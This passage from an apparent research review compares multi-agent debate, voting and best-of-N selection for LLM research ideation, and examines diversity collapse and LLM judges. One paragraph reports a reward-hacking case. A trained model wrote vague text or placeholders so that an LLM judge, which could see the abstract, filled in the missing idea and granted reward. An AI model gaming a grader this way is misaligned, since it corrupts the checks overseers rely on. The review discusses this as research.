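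Training one agent without debate and another without spark could isolate the effect of debate. It would take less compute to disable debate in the trained agent and measure how much worse its proposals became.

### Does criticism make ideas safer?

Criticism might make ideas more feasible but less novel, because a reviser can answer many objections by switching to familiar methods. Two of the studies scored novelty and feasibility separately, and the table shows the changes in points on a ten-point scale. The last four rows come from Chen and colleagues' experiments in *Beyond Brainstorming*.

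| Comparison | Judge | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirSci against AI Scientist | PhD students | +0.30 | +0.34 |
| Team from different disciplines against one agent | Qwen3-32B | +1.01 | +0.34 |
| Team from different disciplines against one agent | o1-mini | +0.87 | +0.05 |
| Early-career team against one agent | o1-mini | −0.30 | +0.34 |
| Twelve rounds against five | o1-mini | +0.37 | −0.11 |

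The first three comparisons give no sign of a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. The teams' ideas were more novel and either slightly more feasible or about as feasible. The debate in *Distill, Debate, Discover* similarly made ideas much more novel and barely changed their feasibility.

Novelty and feasibility moved in opposite directions in the last two rows. The early-career result probably reflects the instruction to act inexperienced. The effect of longer discussions is the opposite of what one would expect if discussion removed everything unusual from ideas.

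This may be because the agents in these teams were supposed to cooperate. A critic that asks only about missing details and two-month deadlines could well have the opposite effect.

Ueda and colleagues generated 700 ideas for each version. Scoring these separately for novelty and feasibility could help settle the question with little extra work, since it would show how each additional round of criticism affected both.

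The novelty scores in most of these studies also come from LLM judges, which may not know the relevant literature. Ding and colleagues found the same weakness in the 24 runnable research systems they examined, only 38% of which reported any method for verifying novelty.

### Where more discussion stops helping

When Chen and colleagues extended discussions from five rounds to eight in *Beyond Brainstorming*, o1-mini's overall score rose from 7.96 to 8.09. A further extension to twelve rounds added only 0.02, and extra agents made almost no difference. In Ueda and colleagues' experiment, a fourth round barely reduced duplicates further, and a fourth critic did not reduce them at all.

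Su and colleagues instead found the highest novelty with eight agents and five turns. They attribute the later decline partly to reduced engagement and fatigue, although language models don't get tired. A longer discussion also lengthens the prompt, which gives a model more opportunities to repeat itself or lose track of a good early idea.

The peak may also be partly noise. In one set of runs, teams of four had overall novelty scores of 1.75, 0.90, 2.36, 2.00, 3.40, 2.91 and 2.53 as the number of turns rose from one to seven. It is hard to believe that a second turn halves novelty and a third more than doubles it. The score multiplies and divides several quantities, including citation counts, so a few highly cited papers could change it a lot. Five turns are probably better than one, but these results give no reason to use ten.

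*Beyond Brainstorming* suggests that the plateau occurred because all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so a fourth or fifth agent had few facts or objections that the first three lacked. If so, adding agents should work better when each one contributes something different.

*INDIBATOR* (2026) tests this on a more concrete task, designing molecules that block the enzyme JNK3. The number of agents increased from 5 to 50, and each debate ran until the group had proposed 1,000 molecules. Performance fell as agents were added to an ordinary debate, but rose when each agent had a distinct profile grounded in facts.

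The ordinary agents may have done worse in large groups because they had no chance to respond to each other, since a large enough group reached 1,000 molecules in a single round. Agents with distinct profiles needed those responses less because their first proposals already covered more possibilities. This gives a designer with a fixed budget a reason to make the agents different before adding more rounds. But molecules are easier to score than research proposals, so the result may not carry over.

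### When every discussion ends in the same place

A scientist who runs a system five times on the bee question probably wants five different explanations. If each run produces an excellent plan to test the same fungicide, the last four plans are worth much less than the first, and scoring each plan separately would not reveal the repetition.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of debate on ideas directly in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*. One of their four tasks was to propose scientific ideas from a single keyword, with keywords from 22 fields. In the standard debate, five copies of a model each wrote an idea, read all the others, and revised over two rounds. The same model then picked one of the final versions.

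The researchers ran every method 15 times per keyword and had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, score quality out of 100. They measured variety with the Vendi score described earlier, which here runs from 1 for five identical ideas to 5 for five unrelated ones.

| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma-3-12B | Variety, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.5 | 2.54 | 75.3 | 2.69 |
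| One agent revising its own answer | 69.7 | 2.59 | 81.8 | 2.72 |
| Best of five independent answers | 67.2 | 2.58 | 76.3 | 2.66 |
| Debate among identical agents | 74.0 | 2.47 | 82.5 | 2.44 |
| Debate among agents with different expertise | 72.2 | 2.58 | 81.9 | 2.70 |
| Creative-MAD | 71.5 | 3.04 | 82.2 | 3.51 |

Debate among identical agents raised quality by about seven points over a single answer with both Gemma and Qwen, but it also produced the least varied ideas. Variety fell by about 9% with Gemma and 3% with Qwen, and the drop with Qwen was not much larger than the normal variation between groups of runs.

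Picking the best of five independent answers left variety almost unchanged, so the final selection is unlikely to have caused the loss of variety. This suggests that the exchange between agents did. The comparison is less convincing as a control for quality, because five agents that answer once and revise twice write 15 answers, while the method without debate writes five.

With Gemma, a single agent that revised its own work scored almost as high as the debating agents, and its ideas were slightly more varied than those from single answers. The judge favoured debate more clearly in direct comparisons, where the debating agents won 55.6% of their matches against all the other methods and the self-revising agent won 26.7%.

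This helps reconcile Nguyen and colleagues' results with Ueda and colleagues'. Ueda and colleagues found that criticism made ideas more varied, but their critics commented on ideas without offering any of their own. In a debate, each agent reads several competing answers and can adopt the most popular one. Both studies found a small gain in variety when a model criticised and revised its own work. Agents may therefore converge because they read each other's ideas rather than because of the criticism.

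Separate debates can converge on the same idea, even though the groups never communicate, because all the groups start out favouring the same one. Suppose that a model blames the fungicide in 40% of its answers about the bees and never repeats any of its other explanations. If five agents answer independently and then all adopt the most common explanation, or choose one of the five at random when no two agree, the fungicide will win about 70% of the debates.

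### Better teams, narrower ideas

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared the same kinds of team as in *Beyond Brainstorming*, this time on variety as well as quality. Each kind of team held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3, which also judged the quality of the proposals.

Teams of experts from different disciplines had the highest overall quality score, 8.50 out of 10, but the lowest Vendi score, a measure of variety, at 4.65. Early-career teams scored 7.88 for quality and 8.08 for variety. The experts' proposals therefore scored about 0.6 points higher for quality but were more than 40% less varied. Teams that mixed senior and junior agents scored 8.32 for quality, and their proposals converged less than the experts' did.

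The researchers suggest that agents with distinct expert roles settle on safe generalities that everyone can accept. When the agents talked as equals, senior agents produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so the loss of variety seems to come from combining expertise with a hierarchy or fixed roles rather than from seniority alone.

Larger groups did not help much. The reported figures imply that the Vendi score rose only from about 3.1 with three agents to about 3.3 with seven.

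These tests mostly compare groups with other groups, so they show which discussions converge most but not how much variety a group loses compared with one agent working alone.

The two 2026 studies also had conflicting results on whether agents converge during a discussion. Nguyen and colleagues found that the agents' answers became more alike with every round. Chen and colleagues found that proposals became slightly more varied as a session continued, though separate sessions still ended with similar proposals. Varied proposals within one session therefore don't guarantee that another session will reach a different conclusion.

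*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of entire systems, including ResearchAgent and Co-Scientist. Each system received the same five paper titles and abstracts, and the simplest alternative was a single direct prompt. The systems searched, wrote and reviewed in different ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of debate from that of, for example, a search tool that keeps returning the same papers.

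### How to measure variety

All these findings depend on how the researchers judge whether two ideas are similar. Chen and colleagues asked five experts which of two sets of proposals was more varied. The Vendi score matched the experts' judgments 87% of the time, and the average distance between pairs of proposals matched them 81%. That is good enough for comparing methods, but neither measures whether the unusual ideas in a varied set are any good.

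Night Science sorted proposals into seven broad kinds of research and measured how evenly the proposals covered them. Its trained agent scored 0.94 and the untrained model scored 0.74, where 1 is perfectly even coverage. But each proposal answered a different grant title, so this result does not show whether the agent would produce different ideas for the same goal. The paper also does not report this score for the agent without debate and spark.

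Counting duplicates is simpler but misses a lot. Take five ideas in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7. No pair crosses Ueda and colleagues' threshold of 0.8, so all five count as distinct. The scaled eigenvalues of their similarity table are 0.76 and four of 0.06, which give a Vendi score of

exp(−0.76 ln 0.76 − 4 × 0.06 ln 0.06) ≈ 2.4

By this measure, the five ideas count as fewer than two and a half unrelated ones, about the same as the ideas from Nguyen and colleagues' standard debates. A de-duplication filter would not remove any of them.

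### How to keep ideas apart

Adding experts from more fields has mixed effects on the variety of ideas. In Ueda and colleagues' experiment, a writer from another field increased the share of distinct ideas from 0.77 to 0.81, while a critic from another field left it at 0.76. In Nguyen and colleagues' debates, different kinds of expertise brought variety back to roughly the level of a single answer, but the agents still converged during the discussion. Chen and colleagues' interdisciplinary teams produced the least varied ideas of all.

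Creative-MAD, the last method in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, makes two changes. It gives each agent a way of thinking, such as reasoning by analogy or examining practical consequences, and repeats that instruction in every round. It also lets each agent read only the two answers that differ most from its own, so the agent never sees what the majority thinks.

Qwen's scientific ideas were more varied when the agents read answers that differed more from each other. The Vendi score, which measures diversity, was 2.75 when they read the two most similar answers, 2.88 with two random answers and 3.04 with the two most different ones. Quality stayed about the same.

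Human judges in a pilot test broadly agreed with these measurements. They found Creative-MAD's ideas more varied than those of a standard debate in 35 of 40 cases, and most often rated the two equal in quality. Nguyen and colleagues also describe cases where the more varied output went off topic or ignored a requirement. A scientist with strict constraints, such as a laboratory that has only cell cultures, would need to check for such failures.

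Chen and colleagues had their agents use the nominal group technique, a human brainstorming method in which participants write down ideas privately before discussing them. The agents started with much more varied ideas when they did this. Dividing the agents into subgroups worked more slowly, but those agents kept challenging one another for longer.

*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) describes a system whose agents also propose ideas independently. The ideas then compete, and the system returns only the winner. Proposing ideas independently keeps the majority from influencing them early on, but returning only one discards most of the variety. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future systems could return several different finalists.

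The effect of rearranging the discussion may also depend on the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, splitting agents into subgroups reduced the variety of ideas when the agents ran on o1-mini, although that comparison also changed the agents' roles. Agents running on GPT-5.1 produced a narrow range of ideas however the researchers arranged the discussion. If a model strongly tends to produce certain ideas, separate groups will often produce the same ones without any pressure to agree.

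De-duplication is still worth doing because it saves a scientist from reading the same proposal twice. But it cannot add ideas that the system failed to generate, and it can miss a more important kind of repetition, where different proposals depend on the same assumption. Three proposals that each blame a different fungicide for the bees' deaths could all pass the filter, yet all would fail if gut bacteria turned out not to matter. A more useful filter would group proposals by the assumptions they depend on and keep the best one from each group.

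## Would the same computation do as well without debate?

In most of the ideation experiments above, the teams that discussed their ideas made more model calls than the single agents they beat. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, while a single prompt takes one. If the debate produces a better answer, the improvement may come from the agents' arguments or simply from making 15 attempts instead of one.

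The number of calls understates the gap, because from the second round on each agent also reads what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many single answers would use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a single call's tokens that are output. If r is 0.8, the 15-call debate uses as many tokens as 47 single answers.

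### What voting achieves on its own

When a question has a definite answer, the simplest way to spend extra calls is to ask it several times and take the most common reply. Researchers call this self-consistency, or majority voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers and five agents answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The probability that at least three are right is

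10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

Before any debate, the group is right about 68% of the time, eight points better than a single agent. Comparing a five-agent debate with one agent would make that gain look like an effect of debate.

Voting doesn't help when a model repeats the same mistakes. If a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and makes the same mistake every time on the rest, accuracy stays at 60%. Voting lowers accuracy when the model leans towards a wrong answer. If five agents each have an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time.

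### Debate against voting

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; also known as *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and allowed each debate about six model calls. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single bare prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, no debate method significantly beat this one-call baseline more than 20% of the time.

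In one of the exceptions, a method called AgentVerse scored 86% on a programming benchmark, compared with 78% for the step-by-step prompt. AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the agents the results, so they had evidence that the single model lacked.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated voting from debate more cleanly. They had five agents answer, took a vote, and then let agents debate for two, three or five rounds. The vote always used less computation because it needed only the opening answers. Across seven benchmarks, voting scored higher on average than all nine versions of debate, with both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

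With Qwen, the whole difference between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best overall version of debate scored 76%. Both average about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is left out. Du and colleagues found the reverse on arithmetic in 2023, when debate beat voting by 13 points, so the choice of model and prompt evidently matters a lot.

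*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), a larger replication, compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, using 23 open models. Debate scored four points higher than a single agent and about the same as the vote, although it used 3.4 times as many total tokens as the vote. Debate initially seemed to trail the vote by 1.8 points. The researchers then found that long debates exceeded the amount of text some models could read, and fixing this removed most of the gap.

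| Test | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, seven benchmarks | 79.0% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, four benchmarks | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

In the first row, "one answer" uses the step-by-step prompt and debate uses Du and colleagues' method. The rows from *Debate or Vote* show whichever version of debate had the highest average, which slightly favors debate.

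Debate may work better when the agents use different models. When Zhang and colleagues let each agent draw at random on GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1-70B, Du and colleagues' debate method averaged 76.7%, up from 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini alone. But a vote among mixed models might have improved as well. Ferreira and colleagues compared voting with debate in 80 teams of three different models, and voting scored 89.4% while debate scored 88.4%.

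Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which debate or another multi-agent method beat a single answer and was also tested against a stronger baseline, such as a vote. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline. The nine studies are not a fair sample of the literature, since six of them set out to question multi-agent methods.

He also tested a control in which agents received messages from debates about different questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They scored 56.7% in a normal debate and 55.0% with the irrelevant messages, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agents therefore probably benefited from making another attempt, not from each other's arguments.

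### Stronger models and better debates

Most of these models are small, and a small model may be too weak to recognise a good argument. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger, though well behind the best models of late 2026. They asked questions that require several facts in sequence, and gave a single agent the same limit on "thinking" tokens as a whole team. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8% across four models and two benchmarks. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.0%.

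Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder benchmark, MuSiQue. Debate beat the single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. However, when the single agent was also told to work through the question's ambiguities before answering, it reached 45.5%. Single agents tended to stop well short of the limit, so part of debate's lead may come from doing more thinking.

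Other tests favour debate at similar cost:

- In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred unstated attributes of products such as clothing and food. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9% and a vote 86.7%.
- *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares methods by computing time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts the multi-agent advantage there at two points on average, but read it from published charts without an exact match in cost.
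- In *L-MAD* (2026), which covers legal reasoning, models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion than when they reasoned separately and voted. For models with 8 billion parameters, voting was better.

The *L-MAD* result fits the idea that debate needs capable participants. But it is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which voting and the best debate performed almost equally well.

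The most serious rebuttal concerns the kind of debate. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in another model's work, which is close to what a critic does with a research proposal. When the debaters had to defend opposite sides, they invented evidence and overstated their case. For four of the six pairs, this kind of debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model working alone, on a measure that mainly rewards finding all the errors.

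The team then told the debaters to supply evidence the other had missed and to concede correct points. Debaters had to quote the text they relied on, and a program checked that the quotations were exact. This collaborative version beat both self-consistency and voting with the same token budget. The quotation check may explain much of the gain, because it stops a debater from winning with evidence that doesn't exist.

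### Why debate may leave the odds unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from one round to the next.

Each agent's belief can be pictured as an urn of ten marbles, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a marble at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. After five such agents answer, each reads all five answers, including its own, and for each one adds a marble marked with that answer to its urn.

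On average, three of the five answers are right. The urn then holds nine right marbles out of 15, which is still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, the share rises to 10 out of 15, or 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 8 out of 15, or 53%. In general, if an urn holds A marbles, a share p of them right, and the agent reads N answers, the expected share afterwards is

(Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p

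Debate improves some answers and worsens others, and the gains and losses cancel out. Voting on the five opening answers produces a net gain because the majority is right more often than any one agent.

Debate can even remove the advantage of voting. All five agents are influenced by the same answers, so an unlucky round pushes them all towards the same mistake, and a later vote can't correct it. In the extreme case, everyone copies one agent chosen at random, and the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent, instead of the 68% it would get by voting without debate.

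In the experiments, the individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts, but it drifted down on formal logic.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail if the agents are different models or if each reads only some of the others.

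The more questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the treasure-chest problem, an agent that reads the correct working can check the sum. If correct arguments are even slightly more persuasive than incorrect ones, belief in the right answer rises on average and is no longer a martingale. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from each other.

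Researchers have tried several ways to create this upward drift. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) considers agents that express confidence, which helps if they are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to judge the arguments they read, so that their private critique favours the truth. Some models may not need this training. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model behaved roughly as the martingale predicts, while a newer Qwen3 model of similar size kept outperforming voting.

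To measure how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to as much as 84%. No real system has the key, so they also let agents keep any answer that matched the majority. This version scored about 76%, roughly the same as a plain vote.

Giving agents different evidence should help more. If every agent reads the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer, although discussion may still help a model use what it has read. Tran and Kiela make this argument in favour of single agents, and note that it weakens when one agent can't make good use of a long or corrupted text. Agents with different papers, like the experts in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, can give each other new information.

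Agents also have to share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a choice between four candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong candidate, while each agent also had two private facts that supported the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18% of the time and voting with a similar amount of computation found it 1% of the time, both below the 25% expected from picking at random. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. One agent with all the facts was right 93% of the time, which is a reason for an ideation system to give one agent all the relevant papers if it can handle them.

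### How agents talk one another out of correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied what happens to correct answers during debate. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. On a common-sense test, all ten teams got worse, by 3.4 points on average. On grade-school mathematics, six teams improved and four got worse, and the average barely changed. The largest fall was on a general-knowledge exam, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28%.

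Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

In a transcript from Zhang and colleagues, three agents changed their answers even though none had presented a new fact. They had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, each agent found a reason why the other answer was also sensible and adopted it, so the majority moved from "pleasure" to "laughter".

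Whether such switching does harm depends partly on how good the agents were to begin with. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents with wrong answers correct them and 10% of those with right answers abandon them. A group that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 points and loses 6, so it rises to 66%. A group that starts at 90% gains 3 and loses 9, and falls to 84%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the turning point is

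p* = a / (a + b)

where a is the rate of correction and b is the rate of abandonment. In this example it is 75%. The same habit of deferring to others can therefore help a weak group and hurt a strong one.

Ferreira and colleagues found that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones, the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found, yet debate did no better than voting. This can happen because many helpful changes are redundant. If three of five agents start with the right answer and the other two switch to it, both switches count as corrections, but a vote before the debate would already have picked that answer. Debate beats a vote on the agents' initial answers only if it turns wrong majorities into right ones more often than the reverse.

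Conformity also makes agreement a poor sign of accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, the debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A scientist who sees every agent in a system endorse a hypothesis should first ask whether they reached that view separately.

### Ideas cannot be put to a majority vote

Five agents asked to explain the bee deaths will write five different proposals. A program could group similar proposals and return the most common idea, but that would probably be the fungicide again. The most common idea is rarely the most novel, so a system that must return one proposal has to choose it by judging quality.

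The fair baseline for debate is therefore best-of-N selection. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a version of it for any task with free-form answers. A model writes independent drafts, then reads them all in one further call and chooses or combines them, using as many tokens in total as the debate would.

The results on exam questions also carry over only partly to research ideation. A vote on an exam question can be nearly perfect if the right answer is the model's most common one, which leaves debate little to add. A first draft of a research proposal almost always has flaws that choosing among drafts can't fix. The agents' task is also different. In their standard debates, Nguyen and colleagues prompted each agent to filter out clichés and build a stronger concept from the best elements of the others' ideas. This can produce an idea that was in none of the drafts, which a vote can't do.

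In the closest test on free-form text, a small one, Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of 30 news articles. The summaries' overlap with reference versions hardly changed over the rounds of debate. But summarising an article leaves much less room for better ideas than planning an experiment does.

### Twelve calls, spent two ways

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system can make 12 calls. It can write 12 independent drafts and keep the best, or write three drafts, revise each three times, and keep the best of those.

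If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve and selection is perfect and takes no computation, the best of 12 drafts will be, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three will be 0.85 above it. To match the best of 12, the three revisions together must improve each draft by 0.78 standard deviations. That is a lot to expect from criticism, since it would lift an average draft above 78% of all first drafts.

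Now suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality. Selection then gains 0.3 times as much, about 0.49 for 12 drafts and 0.25 for three. Revision has to add only about 0.23 to make up the difference, which would lift an average draft above 59% of the others.

| Judge's correlation with true quality | Best of 12 | Best of three | Revision must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.63 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
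| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything above 0 |

A bad judge strengthens the case for revising one draft rather than generating more, because extra drafts help little if the system can't tell which is best. But the critic is often the same model as the judge. If it can't recognise a better proposal, it may not be able to produce one either, and its revisions could add nothing or make the draft worse.

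Other assumptions also affect the result. If the 12 drafts contain only six distinct ideas while the three drafts are all different, the best of the 12 averages 1.27 under a perfect judge, and revision has to add only 0.42. Language models often repeat themselves, so this adjustment could be large. However, the example treats criticism and rewriting as one call. If they take one call each, 12 calls produce four drafts, each revised once, and that single revision has to add 0.60.

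### The missing test on research ideas

No published study appears to have compared multi-agent debate with best-of-N selection on research ideas at equal compute. The closest is Mo and colleagues' test of their refinement loop, which did no better than the best of three independent ideas. However, the simulated experts in that loop reviewed drafts and did not debate one another. Su and colleagues kept compute roughly similar when they tested VirSci, but they compared it with an agent reflecting on its own work rather than with best-of-N selection.

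Nguyen and colleagues' debates produced 15 answers, while their best-of-five baseline produced five. With Qwen3-8B, picking the best of five raised the quality score by 0.7 points over a single answer. As a rough estimate, if quality follows a bell curve, picking the best of 15 with the same selector would raise it by about one point. Debate among identical agents raised it by 7.5 points, so extra drafts alone probably don't explain the gain. However, a better selector might choose better answers from the same drafts, and the larger model that scored quality may rate text higher just because it has been revised several times.

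A good test would therefore need at least three methods on the same token budget: debate, one agent revising its own drafts, and selection among independent drafts. Experts could then score the proposals without knowing which method produced each one. Researchers could also borrow Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's control and give some agents criticisms written about a different proposal. If those agents' revised ideas were as good as the ones revised with relevant criticism, the content of the criticism would not explain the improvement.

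## Can an AI critic tell a good research idea from a bad one?

Whether a system should use 12 calls for new drafts or for revisions depends on how closely its judge's scores match the ideas' true quality. The other designs also depend on accurate judgments, because a filter rejects the ideas its critic marks as bad, a tournament promotes the ideas its LLM judge picks, and a reviser fixes only the faults its critic reports.

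Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, and the rest of each score reflects how thorough the proposal sounds. If quality and apparent thoroughness are unrelated, the top-scoring of ten ideas will be, on average, 0.46 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.47 above it in apparent thoroughness. For the top-scoring of 1,000 ideas, the figures are 0.97 and 3.09. Choosing from more ideas therefore improves the winner's quality, but it increases apparent thoroughness about three times as much.

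Many matches can average out a judge's random mistakes, but not a steady preference like this one. The effect of that preference builds up when a system rewrites its winners, as Co-Scientist does. Training a model against a judge increases the effect further, because the model gets thousands of chances to learn what the judge rewards. In *Debate as Reward*, a model earned a reward whenever an LLM judge decided that the model's idea matched the method in a published paper's abstract. In early versions, the model learned to write very long or very vague ideas, or to leave a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge's prompt contained the abstract, so the judge filled in the missing idea from it, decided that the result matched, and granted the reward.

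### When one model writes, criticises and grades

In Co-Scientist, Gemini models write the hypotheses, review them and judge the matches between them. Google used the Elo ratings from these matches as evidence of progress. This kind of arrangement can show an improvement where none exists. Suppose a model writes ten equally good drafts and a judge picks its favourite. If the same judge then scores that draft against one chosen at random, the favourite will score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, as long as the judge is consistent. A judge with unrelated tastes would find no difference on average.

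Agents that run on one model also share its gaps in knowledge, which is why the Virtual Lab's Critic had no information about AlphaFold 3. LLM judges also tend to favour their own output. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Self-preference does little harm in a tournament where one model wrote every idea, because every idea gets the same advantage. It matters more when a scientist enters a hypothesis, as Co-Scientist allows, because the scientist's idea could lose to a weaker one that Gemini wrote.

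A check from outside the model avoids relying on the model to judge its own work. Ding and colleagues rank checks by strength, with computer-checked proofs at the top, followed by tests that run code and then physical experiments. Human judgement ranks much lower, and a model's own opinion is at the bottom. FunSearch, for example, made advances in mathematics by keeping only programs that scored well when a computer ran them. By contrast, the paper on the chemistry agent ChemCrow reports that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

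Ding and colleagues found nine systems that act on their own results without human help. Seven only re-ran experiments mechanically, and in another, the developers claimed success without an outside check. The only one with external validation predates LLM agents. The strongest checks can be used only after someone has carried out an idea, so an ideation system has to rely on weaker ones.

### A ranker from 2024

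Si and colleagues chose the judge for their tournament by testing models on papers with known outcomes. They took 1,200 language-model submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, rewrote them as project proposals, and paired accepted submissions with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o. The team used pairwise comparisons because models did poorly when asked to predict directly a submission's score or whether it was accepted.

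This test may overstate the judge's ability, because the model may already have seen which papers ICLR accepted. ICLR announced its decisions in January 2024, and *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives April 2024 as the cutoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data.

The team also ran the whole tournament on these submissions. After one round, the ten top-ranked papers had an average review score of 6.28 and the bottom ten had 5.72. After five rounds, the averages were 6.42 and 4.69. The extra rounds improved the judge's selection of the worst papers much more than its selection of the best. With only ten papers in each group, luck could explain part of this, and a sixth round narrowed the gap again. But the pattern makes sense if faults are easier to recognise than promise, and it suggests that this judge would be better at screening out weak work than at finding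 the strongest.

LLM judges did much worse on the ideas in the study itself. Si and colleagues took the ideas that expert reviewers had rated in the top and bottom quarters, then tested whether each judge could tell which group an idea belonged to. Guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they measured how well one set of experts agreed with another.

| Judge | Agreement with the expert reviewers |
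|---|---|
| Other experts | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring directly | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, scoring directly | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| Reviewer agent from AI Scientist | 43.3% |

The models' percentages are all consistent with a test of 60 ideas. If the test was that size, the best judge got 32 right, two more than a coin toss would on average, and the differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

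The experts also barely agreed with one another, matching only 56% of the time. Reviewers of the ICLR submissions agreed 71.9% of the time by the same measure, but they were reading finished papers with results. If two equally reliable panels make independent mistakes and agree 56% of the time, each is right about two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect judge would match a panel's verdict only that often. The models' low scores are therefore partly due to unreliable expert verdicts, but the scores still give no reason to trust the models.

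Reviewers scored a person's selection of the AI's ideas higher than the ranker's, which noisy ratings can't so easily explain. One of the researchers picked 49 of the AI's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were also among the ranker's 49. The hand-picked ideas received an average overall score of 5.32 out of 10, compared with 4.83 for the ranker's choices and 4.69 for ideas written by human experts. Both selections include the 17 shared ideas, so the person's other 32 choices must have averaged about 0.75 points higher than the ranker's other 32.

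A gap that large would be fairly unlikely if the researcher and the ranker had chosen equally well. But the researcher knew exactly what the review form asked, so another scientist might have chosen less well. Still, the pool evidently contained better ideas than the ones the ranker chose.

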